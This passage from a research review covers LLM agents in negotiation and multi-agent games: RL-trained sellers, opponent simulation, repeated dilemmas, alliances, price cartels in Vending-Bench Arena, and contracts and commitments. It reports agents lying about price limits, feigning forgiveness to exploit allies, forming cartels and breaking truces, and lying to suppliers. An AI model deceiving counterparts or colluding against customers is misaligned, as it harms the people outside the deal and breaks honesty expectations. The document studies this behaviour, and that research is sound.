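Bergemann and colleagues attribute the reversal in the second stage to the reward. Walking away and accepting a loss both earn a surplus share of 0, so the reward encourages the model to close deals but not to refuse bad ones. This fits the 8B seller's results. When no worthwhile deal with GPT-4.1 existed, it initially made a sale in 4 per cent of cases, then in 0.5 per cent after imitation and 4 per cent after reinforcement learning. The reward doesn't fully explain the results of the 8B buyer, whose share per deal fell to 20.4 per cent. Even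 if it had closed every deal, it would have earned less surplus than after imitation, so the second stage made it worse at earning surplus, which the reward was supposed to encourage.

### One seller and several buyers

A seller with only one buyer can't look for someone who would pay more. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller that faced three buyers in separate conversations. The buyers' secret budgets were 40 to 55, 65 to 80, and 100 to 115 per cent of the list price. All three opened at 25 to 30 per cent, so the seller couldn't infer their budgets from their first offers. The seller could send at most seven messages in total and three to any one buyer.

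On each turn, the seller chose a buyer, wrote a message and either named a price, accepted a bid or quit. At the end, a program calculated the reward:

- After a sale: (price − cost) ÷ (list price − cost), up to a maximum of 1
- Without a sale: 0
- After offering or accepting a price below cost, or breaking the format: −1

Over 72 updates, the researchers ran eight attempts at a time and adjusted the model, Qwen3-30B, towards the choices that earned more. The buyers were tough bargainers, copies of the same model from the team's earlier one-on-one study, *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). The trained agent in that study earned more than twice the reward of leading models.

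The seller learned in stages. Over the first 12 updates, it almost stopped going below cost. By update 30, it was closing more sales, but for little more than cost. After that, it learned to try several buyers and hold out for a high price.

One test product was a stroller caddy with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75. The untrained model talked to one buyer and sold it for $19.00. The trained model quoted the list price to all three, saw that only one kept raising its bids, and sold to that buyer for $32.50. The table compares the trained seller with its untrained version and the two strongest of the other models:

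| Seller | Sales made | Share of the gap between cost and list price | Sold to the highest-budget buyer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 82.8% | 70.0% | 99.5% | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 68.0% | 18.1% | 38.2% | 0.12 |
| Kimi K2.6, thinking | 63.8% | 12.8% | 48.4% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 35.5% | 4.8% | 57.1% | −0.15 |

The middle two columns cover only completed sales. GPT-5.1 contacted nearly all the buyers but usually sold to the wrong one. A much more capable model can evidently lack a skill that a smaller one learns in 72 updates.

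Some of the trained seller's profit was new value, because the seller made more sales and the goods went to the buyer who valued them most. The rest was money the buyers would otherwise have kept. The study doesn't show how much of the profit came from each source, since it scored only the seller. In the example, the buyer had a budget of $38.37, so the surplus was $19.62, of which the seller took $13.75 and the buyer kept $5.87.

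Liu, Chen and colleagues also tested sellers against five buyers with less predictable budgets and opening bids. The trained seller still earned the highest reward, 0.54 against 0.40 for GPT-5.1, but it sold the product only 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 95.1 per cent. This is a weak test of how the seller handles unfamiliar opponents, because the buyers came from three stages of a single training run and the seller had trained against one of those three versions.

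### Simulating the counterpart before replying

Researchers can also improve an agent's planning without retraining it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, had agents negotiate repeatedly with the same counterpart. Before each message, the agent goes through these steps:

1. A language model reads the record of past negotiations, summarises how the counterpart behaves and prepares to play its part.
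2. The agent thinks of five different strategies and writes a possible reply for each.
3. For every reply, the agent and the imitation counterpart play out the rest of the negotiation.
4. The program records what the agent would earn in each simulation.
5. The agent sends the reply that earned the most, waits for the real answer and starts again.

In the main game, a seller with a cost of 43 faces a buyer with a budget of 63, and each agent's reward is its own gain. The baseline is the same model answering normally. The researchers also tested the model's reasoning mode and a version in which a model judges the five replies without simulating anything.

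They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 in this game and in one where agents trade two resources. Simulation gave the largest average improvement in 11 of 12 comparisons, though some of its leads were tiny. Turning on the reasoning mode made the average result worse in four of the eight comparisons where it was available. However, when simulation used four candidate replies, Gemini processed about 11 times as much text as usual.

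The models had the same training throughout, so part of their usual shortfall must come from how they plan. But choosing the most profitable reply also overrides any habit of giving way. The version without simulation, in which a judge picked the reply, helps to separate the two explanations. As a seller, Qwen3 improved by 18.1 points on the study's scale without simulation and by 18.5 with it. As a buyer, it improved by 4.1 points without simulation and by 10.0 with it. Looking ahead therefore mattered mostly for the buyer. The seller may already have been able to think of tougher replies but not chosen them, as its obliging behaviour in the car negotiations would suggest.

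In the resource game, where both agents can gain, their combined value was highest when both used simulation. Better planning by both agents can therefore help the pair even when each pursues only its own reward.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also prove that no strategy is best against every opponent. Their proof pairs each strategy with an opponent that agrees only after receiving the message that strategy is least likely to send. Such an opponent is contrived, but a milder version of the problem appeared in practice when the researchers gave agents seven different instructions, such as to be fair, cunning or fully rational, and none did best against all the others.

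### What a selfish reward teaches

Training an agent on its own payoff can improve its skill and change its disposition at the same time. Miceli-Barone and colleagues, whose grocery sales experiment is described earlier, trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit. Under several training set-ups, it got better deals and became less honest. When they trained the buyer and seller together, the agents became aggressive, prices favoured the seller, and their combined gain fell below that of the untrained pair. In every negotiation, some price would have benefited both sides, so the combined gain can only have fallen because more negotiations ended without a deal.

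The multi-buyer study did not score honesty, but in its stroller caddy sale the trained seller made a false claim. It told the eventual buyer "I cannot accept less than list price" when its real limit was $18.75, and it later accepted $32.50. Many people would consider this ordinary haggling, but nothing in the reward discouraged more serious lies.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar effect on cooperation. The researchers trained copies of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models together in several games, rewarding each copy only for its own result. All of them ended up playing greedily. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every model at first earned more on average than greedy players do, but lost that advantage during training. This kind of training can therefore remove a model's cooperative habits.

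The bargaining studies measured different parts of this problem:

| Study | Counterpart's gain | Honesty | New counterparts or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and colleagues | Follows from deal rates and shares | No | o3-mini |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | No | No | Closely related buyers |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Combined value in one game | No | Models from several companies |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Other price ranges |

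Training by imitation still worked well in Bergemann's test against o3-mini, which the trained models had never faced. It raised the 8B buyer's share of the surplus in its deals from 11.2 to 36.1 per cent.

### The same model before and after training

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) comes closest to a test that would settle the question. The researchers trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers negotiating contracts with seven to ten issues. The reward was the seller's own score, from 0 to 1, if the two sides reached a deal and −0.3 if they didn't, with small deductions for badly formatted or very long negotiations. Each model went through the same 1,152 negotiations before and after training, with two buyers it had not trained against, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The researchers recorded the two sides' combined score as well as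 the seller's.

With the same training settings for all four models, the seller's average score rose by 0.001 for the smallest and 0.078 for the largest. Small models may still be able to learn to bargain with different settings. The second-smallest improved by 0.089 when the researchers tripled the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be luck.

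After training at the higher rate, the two largest sellers usually opened by proposing six or more terms at once, although their prompt told them to start conversationally. The final deals were somewhat worse for them than these opening proposals. This fits the car negotiations, where the first price had a large influence, but the researchers can't tell whether the openings caused the improvement.

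When they trained the smallest model at ten times the original rate, most of its improvement came against GPT-5.6-Terra. The buyers in training had also been GPT models, so the seller may have learned to handle that family of models instead of learning to negotiate.

A full test would use this design but also measure honesty. It would also need a second copy of each model, trained on the same negotiations but rewarded for the product of both sides' gains, as in Nash's bargaining solution. Otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether a change came from better bargaining or from the selfish reward.

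In the earlier sale with a surplus of 30, two weak agents gained 12 each on average. If training raises the seller's average to 18 and the buyer still gets 12, the original failure was a lack of skill, and the seller's gain took nothing from the buyer. The seller's gain would be partly new surplus and partly taken from the buyer if the result were 20 and 10, as with the stronger seller in that example. If the seller gets 16 and the buyer 4, training has made the seller hold out so hard that a third of the deals fail. If that happens only to the copy trained with the selfish reward, the cause would be the disposition it learned.

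## What repetition, memory and reputation change

Even an agent trained on a selfish reward can have a reason to cooperate if it expects to meet the same counterpart again. This makes an agent's disposition harder to judge from its behavior, because one that keeps its promises for fifty rounds may only be protecting its future reward.

### When cooperation pays

The prisoner's dilemma described earlier pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one player defects. Suppose both players follow a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other side defects and then defecting for ever. Let w be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. It combines how much the player cares about later points with the chance that there will be another round at all. A player's two options are then worth:

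- Cooperate in every round: 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − w)
- Defect now: 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w ÷ (1 − w)

Multiplying both totals by 1 − w shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, which simplifies to w ≥ ½. Defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so cooperating does at least as well only if the later rounds together count at least as much as the present one.

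The condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since if both players always defect, neither gains by changing alone. The argument also fails if both players know which round is last. Defecting in that round can't hurt them later, so both defect. Since the last round is then settled, their choices in the round before can't affect it, so they defect there too, and so on back to the start. In Payne's nuclear games, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint and then suddenly escalated near the deadline, which at least resembles this pattern.

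### What an agent has to remember

Grim trigger also depends on players recognising each other and never forgetting a defection. An agent remembers only what its scaffold supplies. In the six-party games of Abdelnabi and colleagues, a broken promise could disappear from an agent's visible history after just six messages.

Suppose an agent punishes a defection for k rounds, after which the incident leaves its prompt and the two players go back to cooperating. Cheating still gains 2 points at once, but now costs 2 points a round for only k rounds. Cooperation pays if w + w² + … + wᵏ ≥ 1:

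| Rounds of punishment | Smallest w that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| No limit | 0.50 |

One round of punishment is enough to deter cheating only if future rounds count as much as the present one, but three rounds work almost as well as a perfect memory. A short memory is therefore less of a problem than one that somebody can erase. If the weight on the next round, w, is 0.8 and the victim has a 40 per cent chance of losing its record before each round, the effective weight falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and cheating becomes the better choice. Anthropic points out that people can repurpose an agent at will, which makes its record easy to erase.

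An agent may keep a record and still not use it. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine over a very long series of small tasks. Every model failed badly in some runs, for instance by forgetting orders or misreading delivery schedules. These failures were not clearly linked to when the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, filled up.

### Repeated dilemmas and stable styles

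In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and other models of its time play ten-round games against one another, simple programs and people. GPT-4 scored well in the prisoner's dilemma but was unforgiving. If the other player defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game and so gave up the gains from cooperating. It became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player might make mistakes.

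GPT-4 did worse in a game where two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. A sensible solution is to take turns, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, even against a program that alternated between the two. GPT-4 could predict the program's next move when asked, and it played better when the researchers had it make that prediction before choosing.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), the study of nearly 32,000 decisions mentioned earlier, tested whether models respond to how likely a game is to continue. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against classic strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. Depending on the tournament, each match had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. For a player that cares only about its total points, these chances give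 w values of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, so cooperation can earn more than defection in the first two cases but not in the last.

When the match was likely to end immediately, Google's Gemini models largely stopped cooperating, which is the best strategy in theory, but OpenAI's models kept cooperating. The models often mentioned the likely length of the match in their reasoning, so OpenAI's models seem to have cooperated more from disposition than from a failure to understand the game. Claude was the most willing to restore cooperation after an opponent had exploited it.

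These styles were fairly stable across tournaments, but they are a poor guide to how the same companies' models behave in other games or how later versions behave. In Han and colleagues' experiment, Grok went from the least to the most cooperative of five models when only the size of the penalties changed. In the vending-machine markets described below, Claude models released a few months apart took opposite approaches to price-fixing.

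### Finding the saboteur and losing the deal

An agent with several counterparts can use their track records to decide whom to believe. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* put the same five parties through 20 negotiations in a row, each over a new project. One party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail and disguised its obstruction as ordinary bargaining. A deal needed four of the five votes, so the honest parties could pass one without the saboteur, but only if all four agreed. Every negotiation had at least seven possible deals that would have suited all four.

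The agents kept no transcripts of earlier negotiations. They carried over only a trust score for each counterpart, which ran from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. The researchers compared three ways of updating it. In one, the agent counted each counterpart's good and bad acts, and a program gave older evidence less weight and calculated:

trust = (good acts + 1) ÷ (good acts + bad acts + 2)

In the other two, the agent itself rated each counterpart's conduct, using either a fixed list of five measures or its own criteria. It then moved its trust 30 per cent of the way towards the new rating.

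All three methods worked. In the main setting, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Grok 4.1 Fast trusted the saboteur least in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments by the fifth negotiation. Yet the scores alone brought no significant rise in agreement for either model. The researchers then gave Grok agents the same scores again, this time with advice on how to use them when proposing and voting. These are the agreement rates in a setting with one stubborn negotiator among the honest parties:

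| How agents formed trust | Scores only | Same scores with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Counting good and bad acts | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| Fixed list of measures | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| Agent's own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

Grok agents agreed 45.5 per cent of the time without any scores and 49.0 per cent of the time with the advice but every score fixed at 0.5, so the advice helped much more when the scores contained real information. But in the main setting, which had two stubborn negotiators, the same advice raised Grok's agreement rate by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be chance. Gemini formed more accurate scores than Grok but didn't clearly benefit from the advice in either setting.

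Many of the failed negotiations came close to agreement. An honest party would propose a deal that all four could accept, but one stubborn negotiator would vote against it alongside the saboteur, hoping for better terms. In the main setting, this happened in about 90 per cent of Gemini's failed negotiations and up to 48 per cent of Grok's. Like GPT-4 with the alternating program, the negotiator had relevant knowledge that it didn't use. It usually knew who the saboteur was, but it recognised in only 0.8 per cent of cases that its own vote would decide the outcome.

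Stronger models may be better at dealing with unreliable sources. In the August 2026 study, Anthropic had a Claude agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The prompt didn't warn the agent about this, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports. When the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent. However, the task didn't require the agent to reach agreement with anyone. Anthropic concludes that the models understand that sources have motives but lack "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting".

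### Alliances that have to end

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a game based on Risk in which only one player can win, so every alliance has to end. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each wins by capturing two target regions that the others don't know. Players can see only the territories they hold or border. In private conversations they can promise to send each other troops or not to attack, but nothing enforces these promises.

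Forty people played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with models in the people's place. The middle column averages six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| | People | Average model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
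| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People were significantly less reliable partners than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the gap between people and the average model could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The paper's summary nevertheless describes people as significantly less reliable than the models in general. People seem to have been harder bargainers. They walked away more often than the models and hardly ever promised troops, and those differences are too large to be chance. They also accepted fewer deals without a counteroffer, though that gap narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

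Gemini kept the most agreements, but judging by its private reasoning, it also sent deceptive messages in 31.2 per cent of its negotiations, compared with 20.2 per cent for the average model. A player can do both by honouring a pact while lying about its plans. In one game, Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, and later persuaded Blue to attack Green, another of Yellow's allies. When Blue betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive it and kept accepting its support. Yellow then turned on Blue and won on turn 17.

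O'Neill and colleagues also changed the models' instructions and tested them on 162 starting positions. The usual win rate was 22.2 per cent. It fell to 12.3 per cent when an agent could not negotiate and to 16.7 per cent when it dealt with only one partner. It rose to 30.9 per cent when an agent was told to bargain harder and to 32.7 per cent when it was told to deceive if necessary. Deception therefore helped agents win a single game, but this is weak evidence that it would benefit a firm that deals with the same suppliers every year, because a player's reputation in this game disappears once somebody wins.

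### Sixty turns of bidding and bluffing

*CATTLE TRADE* (Müller and Müller, 2026) tests whether models can keep track of their rivals over 50 to 60 turns of a game. Four players collect sets of animal cards by bidding in auctions and by making face-down offers for one another's animals. An offer can include cards worth nothing, so three cards might be worth 150 coins or zero. The recipient has to accept without looking or make a counteroffer.

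A player's score is the total value of its complete sets multiplied by the number of sets. Three middling sets worth 1,250 in total score 3,750, while the two most valuable sets, worth 1,800 in total, score 3,600. A good player therefore watches which sets its rivals are close to finishing and how much money they have left.

The researchers ran 242 games with seven inexpensive models and three simple programs. One program, which counted the cards and estimated each rival's money from public moves, ranked above six of the seven models. Another, which mostly tried to complete sets, ranked above five. The models had the same information in their prompts and updated their own notes every turn, but none tracked its opponents as well as the card counter. Some bid more than they had, which revealed their money to everybody and restarted the auction. Others bid against themselves or opened trades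 when they had no money.

Gemini 3 Flash was a clear exception and won 72.9 per cent of its games. All the models played with little time to reason, so these results probably understate what the best ones can do. They still show that notes and a complete record of events are not enough for an agent to learn about its opponents.

### Copying whoever earns most

Retaliation and reputation depend on agents being able to tell each other apart. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups in which they can't. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games. Half the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group and half for a selfish one. The models then turned their strategies into programs, so games with many players took little compute to run. Each game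 lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round.

The games were a public goods game, a collective risk game in which everybody benefits if at least half the players contribute, and a game in which players draw on a shared resource that can run out. The researchers simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model and an attitude, cooperative or selfish. After every set of games, each user compared earnings with one randomly chosen peer and copied that peer's choices with a probability of

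1 ÷ (1 + e^−(peer's earnings − own earnings))

Earnings ran from 0 to 1. A user whose peer had earned 0.2 more copied 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they had earned the same. This slight preference for success was enough to reshape the population over 2,000 generations. In the table, welfare is 0 per cent if the group does as badly as possible and 100 per cent if it does as well as possible:

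| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Cooperative users | Welfare, groups of 64 | Cooperative users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

The public goods game shows why group size matters. Each contribution doubles in the pot, which the players then share equally. In a group of 4, a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 of it and loses the other 0.5. In a group of 64, the player gets back only about 0.03 and loses about 0.97. Retaliation also works badly, because a player who sees only the total can't punish a free rider without withholding contributions from everyone else.

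Willis and colleagues argue that group size also matters because users copy players who earn a lot. If half of all users are cooperative, one group of four in 16 will by chance consist entirely of cooperative users. These groups earn a lot, so others copy their members. With 64 players, an entirely cooperative group will practically never form, and in mixed groups the selfish players usually earn more.

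Nobody in this simulation wants a bad result, and each user acts reasonably. But the simulation is simpler than real life, where users don't switch assistants freely and agents can often talk to and identify one another. The researchers present the results as a warning about risks rather than a forecast, and suggest that large groups of agents will need reputation systems, ways to communicate or limits on what agents can do.

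### Cooperation at the customer's expense

Sellers also cooperate when they agree to keep prices high, which makes their customers pay more. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a simulated market as rival sellers with the same wholesale price, each supposed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

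A version of the repetition condition applies to cartels. Suppose n sellers split a profit of 1 equally each round, and each round counts w times as much as the one before. A seller who slightly undercuts the rest takes almost all the profit once, and a price war then leaves nobody any. Staying in the cartel is worth (1 ÷ n) ÷ (1 − w) and cheating is worth about 1, so the cartel holds if w ≥ 1 − 1/n. Three sellers need a w of at least 0.67 and eight need 0.88, so larger cartels should be harder to sustain. Anthropic suggests that agents collude easily because they tend to act alike. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma from the same study, though, agents that could talk settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which cut everyone's rewards.

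The best-known test of this kind is Vending-Bench Arena, from Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses. In the solo version, a model gets $500, a vending machine and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. In the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a game between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, in which all three were paying $1.50 a bottle for the drinks they sold. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, the others agreed, and it immediately cut its own price to $2.14. If every customer chose the cheapest seller, its share of sales would have risen from a third to all of them, while its profit per bottle fell from 65 cents to 64.

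According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces over the whole set of games, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. It also recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved towards price-fixing anyway.

Claude models' record on collusion changed repeatedly between May and September 2026. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still formed price cartels, but less than earlier Claude models had. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate collusion in the Arena. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Opus 5 then proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. By September, Opus 5.5 had considered and rejected collusion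 about thirty times and never taken part, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

Training probably explains much of this. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed the cartels and other misconduct to business-specific training and to training that made Claude resist hostile agents. Anderson says the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, though Andon Labs still found some cartels. If this explanation is right, training a model to protect itself from hostile agents may also lead it to take advantage of others.

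Opus 5.5 refused to collude but was dishonest in other ways. In one run it told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged prices about 21% lower than the real ones. It also refused refunds to customers. GPT-6 Sol, which didn't collude either, was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

The usual measures of negotiation would miss the harm a cartel does, because they count each seller's gain and the sellers' combined profit but not the customers' losses. A developer that trained agents to do well on those measures could therefore make collusion more likely, unless the measures also counted a deal's effects on people outside it.

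### How long a test must be

Many of the experiments described so far last ten rounds or fewer. That is long enough to see whether an agent retaliates and, if the betrayal comes early, whether it forgives. It is also long enough for collusion to start, which took Anthropic's sellers only three rounds. But when the agents know which round is the last, researchers can't easily tell a cooperative agent from one that is waiting until then to defect. A random ending, as in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, avoids this problem.

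Reputation effects take longer to appear. Agents needed up to five full negotiations to identify the saboteur reliably, and Yellow took 17 turns to finish exploiting Blue. A test of whether agents use what they learn has to continue long after they have learned it, so 20 negotiations were more informative than five would have been.

Detecting rare behaviour takes far more turns. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking an agreement on each turn, a test of 175 turns has a 16 per cent chance of catching it, and a test of 2,000 turns has an 86 per cent chance. These lengths come from an Andon Labs conference slide, described by AI Engineer (2026), that lists 2,000 turns for the Arena and 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks it compares.

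Long runs are noisy and expensive, however. On the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the solo test, Opus 5 averaged $11,182 ± $2,094 over five runs and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619 ± $1,338, so their ranking may be due to chance. A single run costs about $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with the stronger GPT-6 Astra, so twenty runs with Astra would cost about $16,000. Researchers could save money by starting many runs from the same saved history, just before an agent has its best chance to betray an ally. They would still need some complete runs to find out how often agents reach that point on their own.

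## Whether contracts and commitments can prevent conflict

An enforced contract could work even between strangers who meet once, whereas reputation can keep an agent honest only if its counterparts remember what it did and may meet it again. So if agents bargain badly or fight when left to themselves, people might be able to change the outcome with better rules or different goals, without waiting for better models.

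A contract can do this in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 3. The defector then ends up with 5 − 3 = 2 and the cooperator with 0 + 3 = 3. Cooperating now earns 3 whatever the other player does, while defecting earns 2 or 1, so selfish players cooperate.

In *CoopEval* (2026), a set of cooperation tests, each agent drafts such a contract. The group then chooses among the drafts by approval voting, in which an agent can vote for as many as it likes. The dilemma is an easy case, however, because the players are in identical positions and only one behaviour needs to change.

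### Contracts that agents write themselves

Wyse and colleagues tested contracts in a harder game, CT-Bench, where agents spend coloured chips to cross a board. Each agent starts with 14 chips of its own colour and two green ones. An agent that reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and an agent that gets stuck earns nothing.

On 20 of the 80 boards, neither agent needs help. On another 20, each needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, which are asymmetric, the red player can finish alone but the blue player can't.

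Without a contract, agents failed to keep 32 per cent of their promises to pay for each other's steps, either because they chose not to or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen3-30B. The researchers then let the agents negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the first move:

- In a tile contract, the agents agree who will pay for which squares. A judge model turns the terms into a structured list, and once both agents accept it, a program transfers each chip automatically. An agent that can't supply a promised chip scores zero.
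- In a plain-language contract, the agents negotiate the same terms but nobody writes them up. The judge rereads the conversation every turn and decides whether it covers the next move.
- In a points contract, an agent promises the other up to 20 of its own points if it reaches the goal.

Tile contracts raised the agents' combined score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On the boards where each agent needed the other, both agents finished 79 per cent of the time with a tile contract, 61 per cent with no contract and 46 per cent with a plain-language contract.

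The plain-language contracts covered about as many squares as the tile contracts, roughly 1.3 per agent. Each agent needed two, so agents still had to arrange more help during the game. Agents with plain-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many of these extra deals, and they nearly always cited the contract when they turned one down. A vague agreement can therefore be worse than none if it convinces the parties that they have solved their problem.

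Contracts helped less on the asymmetric boards. Tile contracts raised the blue player's average score by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to the red player's. To see why, suppose the red player can reach the goal alone in six steps, which leaves it with ten chips and a score of 70, while the blue player needs one red chip and scores nothing without it. If each provides the chip for one of the other's steps, both score 70, so the red player gains nothing by helping. If the blue player provides chips for two steps in return for one, red scores 75 and blue scores 65, so both gain.

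But the red player's route avoids blue squares, so the blue player has no squares to cover along it. To get the better deal, the red player has to find a route through blue squares and bargain for help on it. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models miss such opportunities and settle for balanced terms. In 49 per cent of the tile contracts on asymmetric boards, both agents covered the same number of squares.

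Points contracts avoid this difficulty, because the blue player can give points for the chip. Red players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers secured 7.4 more points than they promised, on average. But these contracts were often one-sided, and on 39 per cent of asymmetric boards only one agent was due any points from the other.

The six models were mostly small or older ones, and each played against a copy of itself, usually once per board. Unlike real courts, the program enforced tile and points contracts perfectly. The results are best read as showing how much agents gain from a contract when enforcement is perfect and takes no effort.

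### Commitments that collide

A contract binds both parties at once, but a commitment that one agent makes alone can cause the conflict that contracts are meant to prevent. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Each system needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in 60 per cent before either sees the other's commitment.

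Suppose the resource is worth 100 and a fight leaves each side with 10. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

| | Counterpart locks in 60 | Counterpart stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Lock in 60 | 10, 10 | 60, 40 |
| Stay flexible | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

An agent that locks in gains 10 if its counterpart is flexible and loses 30 if the counterpart locks in too. If p is the chance that the counterpart locks in, locking in is worthwhile on average when 10 × (1 − p) > 30 × p, or when p is below one quarter. Two careful agents could each lock in a quarter of the time and fight in one case out of 16, even though neither has miscalculated or wants a fight.

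DiGiovanni doubts that agents could prevent conflict by making their commitments conditional, with each demanding 60 unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. A counterpart that knows an agent will back down can exploit it by making a high demand, so each agent has a reason to keep its commitment unconditional.

Conditional commitments work better in the prisoner's dilemma than when parties are dividing something. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can instruct its agent to cooperate if and only if the other agent has the same instruction. Both players can see that this improves on mutual defection, the outcome they would otherwise expect. Parties dividing something may disagree about what would happen without a commitment. If each expects to get the larger share, neither will see an even split as an improvement. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of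 Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) identifies this disagreement as an obstacle even when the parties can make binding commitments together.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement gets around the disagreement by making a clash less harmful without changing anything else about the bargaining. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) explains the idea with two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each country has a representative who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. Sending an army is better for a country whatever the other does, so both would normally send one, and they go to war if both demand the desert.

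The countries instead agree to leave their armies at home. They also tell their representatives to treat a clash of demands as if it still meant war:

| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the representatives use | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first country | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second country | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
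| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. If they clash, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and otherwise the outcome is unchanged. Each country makes its instructions conditional on the other's, since a country that disarmed alone would risk invasion.

Multiplying the payoffs with armies by 10 and adding 40 gives the payoffs in the 60 per cent example. If each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, the change raises the average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know or agree on that figure, because neither can lose from the change.

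Formally, let Π(G) be the outcome the representatives reach when they play game G, and let u be what the countries really get from an outcome. A new game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G))

for every country, with certainty. The certainty is what makes it safe. An ordinary Pareto improvement might only be better on average, according to somebody's estimate of how the representatives would behave.

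Oesterheld and Conitzer need to assume two things about the representatives. The first is that the representatives ignore any option that is worse than a particular alternative no matter what the other side does. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the units of the payoffs.

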